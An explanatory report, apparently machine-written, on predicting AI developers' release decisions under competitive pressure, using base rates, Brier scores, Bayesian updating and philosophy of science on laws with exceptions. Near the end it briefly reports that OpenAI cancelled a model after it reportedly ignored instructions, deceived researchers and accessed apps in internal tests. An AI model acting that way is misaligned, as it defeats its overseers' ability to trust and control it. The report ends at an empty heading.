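# Predicting what AI developers and users will do under competitive pressure

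## What is being predicted, and what counts as competitive pressure?

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train and test large models, then decide when to release them, to whom, and with what safeguards. They often make these decisions when a rival is about to launch something similar. Regulators, investors, customers and safety researchers would like to predict the decisions, and many of them rely on the rule of thumb that firms that fall behind cut corners. The rule has exceptions, and judging how well it predicts one company's next launch requires first defining what is being predicted and what counts as "pressure".

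### The options

A release decision is a developer's choice to launch a model, limit who can use it, delay it or withhold it. People often talk about release as a yes-or-no matter. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, instead set out six levels of access, from fully closed through staged, hosted and cloud access to downloadable and fully open. For a forecaster, five options cover most cases:

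- Full launch: anyone who signs up or pays can use the model, which keeps running on machines the developer controls or rents.
- Limited access: only partners the developer has picked can use it.
- Delay: the developer means to launch but waits, usually for more tests or better safeguards.
- Withholding: the developer keeps the model in-house, perhaps for its own research, with no plan to launch.
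- Publishing the weights: the developer puts the model's trained parameters online, and anyone can download and run them.

A developer can patch or switch off a model that runs on its own machines, but it can't take back weights once they are published. For this reason, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with a small group of customers and publishing weights, if at all, after a closed period. Limited access also lets a developer choose who benefits first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) compares a public launch with early access for cyber defenders alone, which leaves attackers one model generation behind. In its calculations, the value of this head start depends on how much more capable the new model is than the old one, and hardly at all on the new model's absolute capability.

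The choice of options affects how a forecaster should word the question. In early April 2026 Anthropic presented a model called Mythos and said it would release it only in phases, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*. A forecaster who had predicted that Anthropic would release Mythos in April and one who had predicted that it wouldn't could both claim to be right. A usable question names the developer, the model, the level of access and a date, for example, "Will any paying customer be able to use this model by 31 March?" The date matters because outsiders can't tell whether a model is delayed or withheld until the company launches it or explains itself.

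### Who decides, and on what evidence

A forecast about "OpenAI" or "Anthropic" is in practice a forecast about a handful of people. At OpenAI, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards a model needs. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, leadership can approve or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, urged OpenAI to end leadership's power to override the advisers. According to the institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive and a designated safety officer made the go/no-go call, then passed it up to the board and a body of trustees. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, and the commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reads the new version as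 giving the science chief, the chief executive, the board and the trustees vetoes over big capability advances.

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?* that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, and that earlier ones, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor, can make it inevitable. They also argue that at most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything, though the US government has been an exception. The Decoder reported that in June 2026 OpenAI restricted its model GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, with officials approving access customer by customer. The government had also forced Anthropic to take another model, Fable, offline after its launch. A forecaster who studies only the developer will miss such interventions.

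The people who decide whether to launch a model have weaker evidence than outsiders tend to assume. Before launch, staff run tests that stand in for real-world danger. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a one-off measurement of what a model can do as a lower bound, because users may later get more out of it, and leaves the final finding to "holistic judgment". The decision can also be rushed. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in a coming model, Astra, which is a much weaker conclusion than finding that Astra had them. It had reached that conclusion the night before, from tests run over the previous few days. Anthropic told prospective investors that it regularly makes judgement calls on whether a model is safe enough to release and may get them wrong, according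 to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Developers also usually have to guess what their rivals will launch next month.

### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic (2026) dates its first framework to September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts eleven other companies that followed. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on these documents.

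Most safety frameworks work roughly like OpenAI's. The company lists the kinds of harm it worries about, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and divides each into tiers. For cyberattacks, the top tier includes a model that, with suitable tools but no human help, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems. Staff test each new model against the tiers, add safeguards to match, and estimate the remaining risk. OpenAI says it will not deploy a model until that risk is low enough.

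This is useful evidence for a forecaster because the company has said in advance what it will do, but the company can also change its rules. Anthropic had issued eight versions of its rules by the end of May 2026, four of them that year, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Both companies have also made their rules depend on what rivals do. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. Anthropic, which had originally committed to pause if its safeguards fell short, said in February 2026 that it would not stop developing a dangerous model once a competitor had released one as good or better, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. Predicting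 whether these companies will restrain themselves therefore requires predicting what their competitors will do.

### Business users and individuals

Users' choices matter as well as developers'. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) distinguishes between developers, deployers (businesses that build a developer's model into their own products), and the end users of those products. The company behind Cursor, a coding tool that combines models from several developers, is a deployer. In this report, a business user is any company that pays for a model to use in its work or products, and an individual user is a person choosing for themselves.

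A forecaster might face one question about each:

- Will Anthropic open its next model to all paying customers within 60 days of a stronger launch by OpenAI?
- Will a bank that runs its customer service on Anthropic's Claude move at least half of that work to a cheaper model by the end of the quarter?
- Will a student who pays for one chatbot cancel the subscription within a month of a rival's launch?

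The bank's decision depends partly on price and partly on what its staff have learned. Know-how specific to one family of models makes it easier to stay, while skills and public resources that carry over to other models make it easier to switch. The decision may also depend on whether AI has paid off at all. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies in which 40% reported AI cost savings below 10%.

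### Competitive pressure and its visible signs

Competitive pressure is the loss of customers, money, staff or influence that an actor expects if it moves more slowly than its rivals. Because this pressure depends on what decision-makers think will happen, a forecaster needs signs of it that are visible before the decision. Inferring pressure from the fact that a company hurried, and then using that pressure to explain the hurry, is circular.

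Rivals' launches are the easiest source of competitive pressure to observe, since they come with dates, prices and test results. They matter because models become outdated quickly. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the quarter before its October 2026 share prospectus came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Some of those customers would presumably have kept paying for an older model if no new one had appeared, so the figure overstates the revenue a delay would lose. Impressive launches also differ in how much they threaten rivals. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) finds that Kimi K3, a Chinese model of July 2026, reached the frontier in capability but offered no clear economic advantage over its competitors after accounting for its speed and the number of tokens (units of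 text) it uses.

Pressure from investors is visible in filings, funding rounds and contracts. Since late 2025, Anthropic has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers. That is nearly 13 years of revenue at its sales pace in the first half of 2026, and it owes the money whether or not its next model is ready. Its quarterly growth fell from 145% in the second quarter of 2026 to 45% in the third. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by thezvi, attributes the drop largely to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with those of OpenAI and others. This is one commentator's reading, but one would expect pressure to affect a company's decisions in such a quarter.

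Usage data can show customers switching, but a developer can be losing badly on traffic while doing fine on spending. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models (those with published weights) handled 13% of text traffic in April 2026 and more than half in August, yet Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the spending. Price cuts are another sign of competitive pressure. OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July, and Anthropic took 20% off its Claude Opus models in September.

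National rivalry changes more slowly. Forecasters can track it through subsidies, export controls and proposed laws. For example, Chinese authorities have issued vouchers that cut firms' computing costs, and a proposed US law would bar federal agencies from using AI made by foreign adversaries. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues that one reason not to halt development is the need to stop authoritarian states from building AI first. Signs like these can help forecast what will happen over a whole year, but they help very little in forecasting whether a launch will slip from May to June.

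Employees can push a company to move faster or to be more careful. A slow company may lose researchers to a faster one, but Amodei also describes recruits who chose Anthropic for its responsible practices, and says the companies they turned down then took more interest in those practices. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories signed a statement asking the US government to help build tools that could slow AI development if necessary.

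### Probabilities and how to grade them

A probability forecast puts a number on an outcome, such as a 70% chance that a company launches within 60 days. Forecasters usually start with a reference class, the set of past cases they compare with the new one. The base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that set.

Suppose that on 20 past occasions a rival launched a stronger model while a hypothetical laboratory was testing one of its own, and that the laboratory launched its model within 60 days on 14 of them. The base rate is 14/20, or 70%. Suppose also that the laboratory's tests had raised an alarm on 5 of the 20 occasions, and that it launched within 60 days on 2 of those 5 and on 12 of the other 15. The base rate among occasions with the same test result is then 40% if the tests have raised an alarm this time, and 80% if they have not. This narrower class fits the new case better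 but rests on less evidence. If one of the five alarm cases had gone differently, the 40% would have been 20% or 60%.

The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, grades such numbers. It is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the launch happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Over the 20 invented cases:

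| Forecasting rule | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always certain of a launch | 0.30 |
| Always 50% | 0.25 |
| Always the base rate, 70% | 0.21 |
| 40% after an alarm, 80% otherwise | 0.18 |

The forecaster who was always certain was right 14 times out of 20 but still scored worse than the one who said 50% every time, because confident mistakes carry a heavy penalty. The two rules with the lowest scores look slightly better than they should, since their percentages come from the same cases used to score them. A fair test would use new cases.

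### Three questions that people run together

Arguments about AI races often mix up whether competitive pressure exists, whether it changes what companies do, and whether it lets anyone predict a particular decision. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks. The experts rated "competitive dynamics" among the most severe, giving it an average 16.6% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations carried on as they were. But the definition they saw already described developers racing and so becoming more likely to release unsafe systems, so the estimate measures how worried they were about that whole chain of events, not how often pressure leads developers to rush.

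Evidence of competitive pressure is fairly easy to find. Amodei calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real". In such a race, each firm lowers its safety effort because its rivals do or might. Anthropic also warned investors that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to less careful competitors. Amodei has some reason to stress this pressure, since he is arguing for laws that would bind his rivals, but the revenue and usage figures support his claim.

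To show that competitive pressure changes a company's behaviour, we have to compare what the company did with what it would have done without the pressure. A company that launches early might have done so anyway. It can also be unclear whether competition makes a company more or less likely to release a model. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers predicted whether companies would release models able to speed up AI research. Those who expected a public release cited competition and the need for funds. Many others expected companies to keep such models in-house, and in 12 interviews participants said that a release could help rivals catch up.

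Predicting a single decision is harder still. Suppose that pressure raises the chance of a launch within 60 days from 40% to 70%. Any study with enough cases would find an effect that large, but a forecaster who predicted a launch whenever a developer was under pressure would still be wrong three times in ten. The leading developers were also under heavy pressure almost constantly in 2026, both when they launched models and when they held them back, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Forecasters therefore can't use the presence of pressure to tell these developers' launches from their delays. They need something that varies from month to month, such as a rival's launch date, a sudden loss of customers or a failed safety test.

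## Can a generalisation with exceptions support a prediction?

Philosophers of science generally accept that a rule with exceptions can support a prediction, provided that the prediction is a probability. The hypothetical laboratory described earlier launched within 60 days on 14 of the 20 occasions when a rival brought out a stronger model. A sceptic might object that the six exceptions disprove the rule "this laboratory hurries when a rival gets ahead", and that nobody should base a forecast on a disproved rule. Philosophers have argued over versions of this objection since the 1950s, mostly with examples from medicine, economics and history. They disagree about what such a rule means and how much one can infer from it about a single case.

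### Deductive and statistical arguments

In *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (1962), the philosopher Carl Hempel distinguished two ways of explaining or predicting an event. A deductive argument starts from a law without exceptions. For example, all sodium salts turn a flame yellow and rock salt is a sodium salt, so this crystal of rock salt will turn the flame yellow. If the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. A statistical argument starts from a law that holds in most cases. For example, almost all streptococcus infections clear up quickly after penicillin, and John Jones took penicillin for his, so he will almost certainly recover quickly, though he could stay ill even if both premises are true.

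The invented laboratory fits either form, depending on the rule:

| | Deductive argument | Statistical argument |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | The laboratory always launches within 60 days of a rival's stronger launch | The laboratory does so with probability 0.7 |
| Fact | A rival launched a stronger model today | A rival launched a stronger model today |
| Conclusion | The laboratory will launch within 60 days | Given the rule and the fact, the probability of a launch within 60 days is 0.7 |

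A single delay would refute the first rule but not the second, which leads us to expect three delays in ten. The delay might still be a reason to lower the 0.7 a little.

The statistical rule also covers more than the record of 14 launches in 20. For Hempel, a statistical law applies to possible cases as well as past ones. A fair four-sided die has a one-in-four chance of landing on a given face even if nobody ever throws it. We can believe this because we can see that the die's faces are alike. For the laboratory, we have only the 20 occasions, so a forecaster who gives a probability of 0.7 for the next occasion is assuming that it will resemble them.

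Hempel thought that "the laboratory will probably launch" was shorthand for a relation between a conclusion and particular evidence, not a complete statement about the laboratory. If the evidence is only that a case is of kind F, and that a proportion r of Fs are G, then the probability that this case is G, relative to that evidence, is r. One can think of r as a fair betting price, so if r is 0.7, a ticket that pays a dollar if the laboratory launches is worth 70 cents.

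New information can change the probability that a statistical argument gives, whereas a valid deduction stays valid whatever facts are added. Once the laboratory's safety tests have raised an alarm, for example, the same reasoning gives 40% instead of 70%. The two arguments don't contradict each other, since they start from different evidence, but a forecaster has to give one number. Hempel's answer, taken from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, was to use all the available evidence except what makes no difference to the probability, so a forecaster who knows about the alarm should not say 70%.

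Physicists can often follow this advice. Hempel predicted that 10 milligrams of the radioactive gas radon would shrink to between 2 and 3 milligrams in 7.64 days, which is two half-lives. He could ignore the temperature and pressure because physicists know that neither affects the decay. Nobody has a comparable list of what a forecaster can ignore about an AI company. Hempel also conceded that no system of inductive logic then available could turn everything a forecaster knows into a single probability.

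### Quasi-laws and expert judgement

Olaf Helmer and Nicholas Rescher, researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had already proposed a way to work without such a system. *On the Epistemology of the Inexact Sciences* (Helmer and Rescher, 1959) is about fields such as engineering, medicine and most of the social sciences, where people have to make predictions but have few strict laws to go on. Instead, they have "quasi-laws". The people who use a quasi-law know roughly when it applies but can't list every condition. An apparent exception doesn't overturn it if they can show that the case was unusual, by pointing to a condition that normally holds but failed in this case.

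*Who's Afraid of Ceteris-Paribus Laws?* (Lange 2002) adapts an example from Rescher about the eighteenth-century British navy. The rule is that only aristocrats became commissioned officers, unless a man had an aristocratic patron, committed fraud, showed exceptional gallantry as a common sailor, "or something like that". A historian who came across an officer of humble birth would look for a patron, and finding one would not count against the rule. But if the historian kept finding such officers with no patron, fraud or act of gallantry to explain their commissions, the historian would have to abandon the rule.

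"AI developers launch quickly when a rival overtakes them" could be a quasi-law of this kind. A delay that followed a government order, like the restrictions on GPT-5.6 in June 2026, would be an exception with an explanation. Repeated delays with nothing unusual to explain them would count against the rule.

Hempel had treated explanation and prediction as having the same logical structure. Helmer and Rescher accepted this for the exact sciences but denied it for the inexact ones. Explaining a launch requires strong grounds for why it happened instead of a delay, while predicting it only requires showing that it is more credible than the alternatives. Forecasters can therefore use evidence that is too weak to explain an event. Helmer and Rescher recommended getting such evidence from expert judgement and from simulation, including games in which people play the decision-makers.

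An expert can supply knowledge that nobody has turned into a rule. For example, a former employee may know that the laboratory's chief executive never approves a launch while a particular adviser objects. This fact would not appear in a table of past launches, but it could matter more than anything that does. Such local and tacit knowledge is hard for anyone else to check, but Aligica (2003) argues in *Prediction, Explanation and the Epistemology of Future Studies* that it plays a surprisingly large part in successful prediction.

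According to *Epistemology, Social Technology, and Expert Judgement* (Aligica and Herritt, 2009), Helmer even held that social scientists can treat quasi-laws in the same way as the natural laws of physics. But exceptions are easy to explain away. Every AI launch has something unusual about it, and a knowledgeable person who likes the rule can always use that to excuse a failed prediction.

### Other things being equal

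Philosophers usually discuss generalisations with exceptions as "ceteris paribus" laws, from the Latin for "other things being equal". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* gives as examples Mendel's laws of inheritance and the economic law that a commodity's price rises when demand rises and supply stays the same.

Earman and Roberts (1999), in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, use a version of the law that prices rise when demand does to show what is wrong with laws qualified by "other things being equal". Without a qualification, the law is false. Prices may fail to rise because sellers haven't noticed the new demand, because buyers and sellers behave irrationally, or because a natural disaster has disrupted the market, and nobody can list every exception. But if we add only "unless something interferes", and have no independent way of telling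 what interferes, the law amounts to "the price will rise unless it doesn't". "Firms that fall behind cut corners, other things being equal" runs the same risk. If we assume that something must have interfered whenever a struggling firm was careful, no evidence could count against the rule.

Helmer and Rescher's demand that every exception have an explanation doesn't remove the risk. Earman and Roberts consider a stricter demand by the philosophers Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey, who required that whatever explains the exception also explain something else, to rule out excuses invented for the occasion. The rule that all spherical objects conduct electricity, other things being equal, passes even this test, although shape has nothing to do with whether they conduct. Whenever a sphere fails to conduct, its molecular structure explains why, and the same structure explains how it responds to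 heat. In the same way, one could defend the rule that AI developers whose names begin with a vowel launch quickly, because each slow launch would have some real explanation, such as a failed test or a shortage of chips. So besides explaining exceptions, a forecaster needs evidence that competitive pressure makes a difference, which means comparing decisions made under more and less of it.

Marc Lange defends these laws by giving a test for whether the qualification "other things being equal" has content. People must be able to judge whether something counts as interference without first finding out how the case ended. Lange imagines a man called Jones who claims he can run a four-minute mile, other things being equal, and lists a muddy track and an injured leg as exceptions. Jones then fails on a good track in good health, and gives the excuse that it was the third Sunday in March. If he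 can count that as an exception, his claim has no definite meaning. Snow on the track would be a legitimate exception, since it resembles mud in the way that matters.

Earman and Roberts worry that a whole community of experts could quietly change what counts as interference as results come in. Lange replies that precise wording doesn't rule this out, because people can reinterpret precise words too. He is right that people acting in bad faith can reinterpret any wording, but a dated list of exceptions makes this easier to catch. Someone forecasting a launch can write down beforehand which events would excuse a wrong forecast, such as a failed safety test or a government order, and refuse to add to the list later.

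A good explanation for an exception preserves the rule but doesn't make the forecast more accurate. If a forecaster gave a 95% chance of a launch and a government order then stopped it, the Brier score is as bad as if the company had changed its mind. Suppose the laboratory always launches unless one of the listed conditions occurs, and this happens on three occasions in ten. The right forecast is 70%, even though the qualified rule always holds. People who say "they'll launch, barring surprises" leave out how often surprises happen, which is the most important number.

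### Prediction without laws

John Roberts, in *There are no Laws of the Social Sciences* (2004), argued that the search for social laws is hopeless. The first step of his argument is that any social law would need a qualification. Social things such as money, markets and classes can take an enormous variety of physical forms, and any rule stated in social terms will fail for some of them. A rule about how currency markets respond to inflation fails if a comet is about to hit the planet, or if a change in brain chemistry is about to make everyone an ascetic. Less outlandish disruptions are much more common, and nobody could list them all.

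Roberts then argues that no qualification can rescue a law that has exceptions. If we can list the interferences, the law was an exact one in abbreviated form. If "interference" covers any case in which the law fails, the law is empty, and if we have no idea what it covers, we haven't stated anything. The remaining possibility, which comes from Lange, is that people share an understanding of what counts as interference but can't fully put it into words. Lange's example in *Natural Laws and the Problem of Provisos* (1993) is a heated metal bar, which expands in proportion to the change in temperature unless, say, someone is hammering on its end. A physicist can recognise this sort of interference without a complete list. Roberts doubts that a social scientist has anything like the same grasp of what could disturb a whole society.

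Roberts thinks that prediction doesn't need laws. He discusses Jeffrey Paige's 1975 study of farming societies, which found that commercial haciendas tended to produce peasant revolts and plantations tended to produce labour reforms. A revolt was also more likely where there had been one recently. Roberts thinks we can treat these findings as statistics about the societies Paige studied, without turning them into a law, and expect similar patterns in other societies if we have reason to think they are similar.

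A pattern can be useful for prediction even when it depends on local circumstances. Roberts's example is that all seawater is salty. This isn't a law of nature, since the Earth could have turned out differently, but we can still use it to predict how seawater will taste. By the same reasoning, 14 launches in 20 can support a forecast of 70% without any law of AI races. The sea will still be salty next year, but a laboratory can replace its chief executive, sell shares to the public or rewrite its safety framework between one launch and the next. On Roberts's argument, a forecaster can project the launch pattern, but still needs reasons to think it will last.

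Lange reaches a similar conclusion but keeps the word "law". In his view, a law needs to be reliable enough for a purpose, and it can leave out influences too small or too rare to matter for it. He quotes John Stuart Mill on the tides, which depend mostly on the sun and moon, although the wind and the shape of the sea bed change their height and timing in particular places. Lange's own example is the rule that larger islands have more species, S = cA^z, where S is the number of species, A the island's area, and c and z constants for a given group of animals and islands. If z is 0.3, an island ten times as large has about twice as many species. A small island close to the mainland can still have more species than a large remote one.

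Lange leaves open whether island ecology has laws. A few large causes may dominate, as with the tides, or there may be many influences of similar size, in which case each island would have to be studied separately. The same uncertainty affects forecasts about AI developers. Over a year, competitive pressure might well be the main influence on the pace of launches, as the moon is on the tides. Over the eight weeks around one launch, it could easily be just one influence among several, along with test results, available chips and the opinions of a few executives.

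### Mechanisms with unknown triggers

In *A Plea for Mechanisms* (1998), the social theorist Jon Elster described mechanisms as a middle ground between laws and mere description. A mechanism is a common, easily recognised causal pattern, but we generally don't know what conditions trigger it, or we can't work out its effect in advance. Proverbs often describe such patterns, which is why so many come in contradictory pairs, such as "absence makes the heart grow fonder" and "out of sight, out of mind". Similarly, some children of alcoholics drink heavily and others never drink. We can understand either result afterwards, but we often can't predict which it will be.

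Sometimes we know that two mechanisms are at work but can't tell which will have the larger effect. A higher income tax gives people a reason to work less, because an extra hour of work pays less, and a reason to work more, because they are poorer. Similarly, after a rival's launch, an AI developer may hurry because it is losing customers, or it may hold its model back because the model now looks second-rate and needs more work.

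Elster therefore thought that we can often explain an event we could not have predicted. Helmer and Rescher had stressed that we can sometimes predict an event before we can explain it. Both can be true of the same launch. Before the launch, the record may justify a 70% forecast by someone who doesn't know what motivates the company. Afterwards, an internal memo may show that fear of losing one large customer decided the matter, although nobody outside the company could have known that this fear would prevail.

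Mechanisms still help a forecaster decide what to look for. If developers hurry when they are losing customers and hold back when their models look weak, a forecaster should follow sales figures and early test scores, and check which of them has coincided with quick launches in the past. But a mechanism can't justify a confident prediction about the next decision. It is equally plausible that a developer that is behind will rush or that it will wait until it has something better, and someone who has heard only one of these explanations is likely to be too sure of it.

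### Pressure on a group and decisions by one member

Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international relations, made a related distinction in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). States have no government above them to protect them, so each must look after its own security. Waltz argued that this situation pushes states to balance against powerful rivals, and that states that ignore the pressure tend to suffer for it. He did not think his theory could predict a particular state's foreign policy. Expecting it to, he wrote, would be like expecting the theory of gravitation to explain the path of a falling leaf.

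Waltz modelled his theory on economics, which makes it easy to apply to AI companies. The theory of markets describes the pressures on all firms in a market, but predicting what one firm will do also requires knowing about its managers, finances and habits. On this view, a forecaster who knows only that a few AI developers are selling similar products to the same customers can expect prices to fall, successful practices to spread and slow developers to lose business, but can't predict whether a particular developer will launch in March.

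Colin Elman objected in *Horses for Courses* (1996) that Waltz had given no good reason to rule out predictions about individual states. He pointed out that Waltz and his followers made such predictions all the time, and that nothing in the theory's logic forbids them. If the predictions are vague or wrong, we should find that out by testing them. Waltz answered in the same issue of *Security Studies* that states under the same pressure respond differently because they differ internally, and that his theory deliberately leaves those differences out.

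Elman makes the stronger case on whether to try. A forecaster loses nothing by predicting one company's launches from the pressure it faces and checking whether the predictions come true. But Waltz's answer explains why the results may be disappointing. "Developers are under pressure" implies "this developer will launch by March" only with further premises about this developer, for example that its leadership overrules its safety advisers when revenue falls. Most of the uncertainty lies in those premises. Competition also takes time to hurt a firm. A developer with billions of dollars in the bank can ignore competitive pressure for several launches before its business suffers.

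Forecasts about a group are often easier than forecasts about one member. Hempel notes that ten tosses of a fair coin will produce at least one head with a probability above 99.9%, although nobody can predict any single toss. If six developers each have a 30% chance of launching a risky model this quarter and decide independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88%. Real developers watch one another, so the true figure would differ. Still, a risky launch somewhere in the industry can be likely even when each developer is unlikely to make one.

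### Which past cases count?

Whichever of these positions a forecaster accepts, a base rate has to come from some set of past cases, and any new case belongs to many such sets. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hempel used a game of chance to show how severe it can be. One urn holds 99 white balls and one black ball, and another 999 urns hold only black balls. A player draws a ticket to choose an urn and then draws a ball from it. If the ticket picks the first urn, the chance of a white ball is 99% when we class the draw as one from that urn, but only 0.099% when we class it as a round of the game.

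In the game, a player who has seen the ticket knows which class to use. The laboratory is harder. Suppose that it sold shares to the public after the twelfth of its 20 past occasions, and that its tests have raised an alarm this time. Its invented record could look like this:

| Past occasions used for comparison | Launches within 60 days | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 14 of 20 | 70% |
| Tests had raised an alarm | 2 of 5 | 40% |
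| The laboratory was publicly traded | 7 of 8 | 88% |
| Publicly traded, and tests had raised an alarm | 1 of 2 | 50% |

All four rows are accurate and describe the present case. Using all the evidence, as Hempel and Carnap advised, means using the last row, which is based on two occasions. Hans Reichenbach, another philosopher of probability, recommended the narrowest class with reliable statistics, but the classes with five and eight cases are both small, and they support opposite predictions. A forecaster could instead assume that the alarm and the stock market listing affect the odds independently and combine their effects, which gives 67%. But that assumption might be wrong, because shareholders may press a company to ignore an alarm.

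Arithmetic alone can't rule out even absurd classes. Following Hempel's recipe, we can form a class from the six past occasions on which the laboratory did not launch in time, plus the present one. At least six of the seven members are failures to launch in time, so if we reason crudely from "almost all", the laboratory will almost certainly not launch in time now. We reject this inference because we know that someone picked the six past occasions by their outcomes. People do something similar less openly when they compare a developer only with companies that famously rushed, or only with companies that famously waited.

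Choosing a class therefore requires judging which features matter, and an expert or a known mechanism can help with that. The 40% deserves more weight than the 88% if people who know the laboratory agree that its leaders take alarms seriously, and less if the safety staff who raised the earlier alarms have all left since. Forecasters who disagree about the laboratory should compare their reference classes before their percentages, because they may accept every fact in the table and still arrive at 40% and 88%.

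## How much should one counterexample change a forecast?

One withheld model disproves the rule that every AI developer releases under competitive pressure, but it only weakens the rule that most do. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI dropped its plan to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays reports that the model had ignored instructions and tried to deceive researchers during internal tests. But OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more models the week before the cancellation, and a spokesperson promised others soon, according to *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* (Israel National News).

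If developers under pressure release 90% of the time, the chance of at least one exception in ten cases is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Fifty releases in a row would be much more surprising, with a chance of about 1 in 200. Deciding how far a single exception should lower the 90% is harder.

### How much evidence is behind the forecast

A forecaster who gives a 90% chance of release is rarely certain that the long-run rate is exactly 90%, since it might be 80% or 95%. Statisticians often describe this uncertainty with a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each rate between 0 and 1 is. Its shape depends on two numbers, a and b, which we can think of as the numbers of models already released and withheld. The forecast chance that the next model will be released is the distribution's average, a/(a + b).

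We update the forecast by adding 1 to a after a release or 1 to b after a withheld model. For a withheld model, Bayes' rule multiplies the curve's height at each rate r, which is proportional to r^(a−1) × (1 − r)^(b−1), by 1 − r, the chance of a withheld model at that rate. The result is proportional to r^(a−1) × (1 − r)^b, which is the same kind of curve with b raised by 1.

Suppose the 90% rests on the equivalent of ten cases, so a is 9 and b is 1. After one exception the forecast is 9/11, or 82%. The same 90% can move much more or much less:

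| The 90% rests on the equivalent of | a and b | After one withheld model | After one release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 case | 0.9 and 0.1 | 45% | 95% |
| 10 cases | 9 and 1 | 82% | 91% |
| 100 cases | 90 and 10 | 89% | 90% |

Anyone who relies on a forecast should therefore find out how many cases the evidence behind it is worth. One way is to ask the forecaster what probability they would give after a single exception. If the evidence is worth n cases, an exception multiplies the forecast by n/(n + 1), so a forecaster who would drop from 90% to 80% is treating the evidence as worth eight cases.

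An exception moves these forecasts much further than a release does, because the forecaster already expected a release. In all three rows of the table, it would take nine releases in a row after the exception to bring the forecast back to 90%.

For the invented laboratory that launched within 60 days on 14 of 20 occasions, one more delay lowers the forecast from 70% to 14/21, or 67%. This change may be too small, because the calculation assumes that the decisions are independent and that the underlying rate stays constant. Several launches that the same executives approved in the same month may provide little more evidence than one launch would, and old cases become less informative as a company changes. If the 20 occasions are worth only five independent ones, the same delay lowers the forecast from 70% to 58%.

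Simple counting fails when there are no exceptions on record. If a developer released all ten of its past models, counting gives a 100% chance that it will release the next one, which treats an exception as impossible. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's remedy was to add one imaginary case of each kind, here one released model and one withheld, which gives 11/12, or 92%. If the developer then withholds a model, the forecast falls to 11/13, or 85%.

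### Evidence for a different hypothesis

The beta calculation works well when the forecaster is unsure of a rate but has no particular rival theory in mind. Sometimes, though, a developer's decision to withhold a model suggests that the forecaster has misunderstood how developers decide. A forecaster might compare two hypotheses. On the "pressure" hypothesis, firms nearly always put commercial considerations first and withhold a model only 5% of the time. On the "caution" hypothesis, safety tests substantially influence their decisions, and they withhold a model 40% of the time.

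A withheld model is eight times as likely under the caution hypothesis as under the pressure hypothesis, since 0.40/0.05 = 8. This number is the likelihood ratio, and applying Bayes' rule means multiplying the prior odds of the caution hypothesis by it. A forecaster who started with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the pressure hypothesis ends with 4 to 8, which is 2 to 1 against it.

The forecast of the next decision changes less. Before the exception, the chance of a release was 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 60%, or 88%. Afterwards it is ⅓ × 95% + ⅔ × 60%, or about 72%. The forecaster now favours the other hypothesis but still expects a release. Returning to 80% confidence in the pressure hypothesis would take five releases in a row, because each release multiplies the odds of that hypothesis by only about 1.6.

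The 8 to 1 ratio depends heavily on the alternative hypothesis. If the caution hypothesis implied that firms withhold 10% of the time, the ratio would be 2, and the pressure hypothesis would still be ahead by 2 to 1. The reason for the exception matters too. A government order that would have stopped the launch under either hypothesis has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it shouldn't change the odds. Officials got OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 in June 2026, so that restriction told forecasters more about how the government behaves than about how OpenAI does.

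Outsiders also see a skewed sample of decisions. Public launches are visible, but a developer can shelve a model without telling anyone, so there are probably more exceptions than outsiders know about. But the exceptions that become public get a lot of attention, so someone working from memory may overestimate how common they are.

### One developer or any developer

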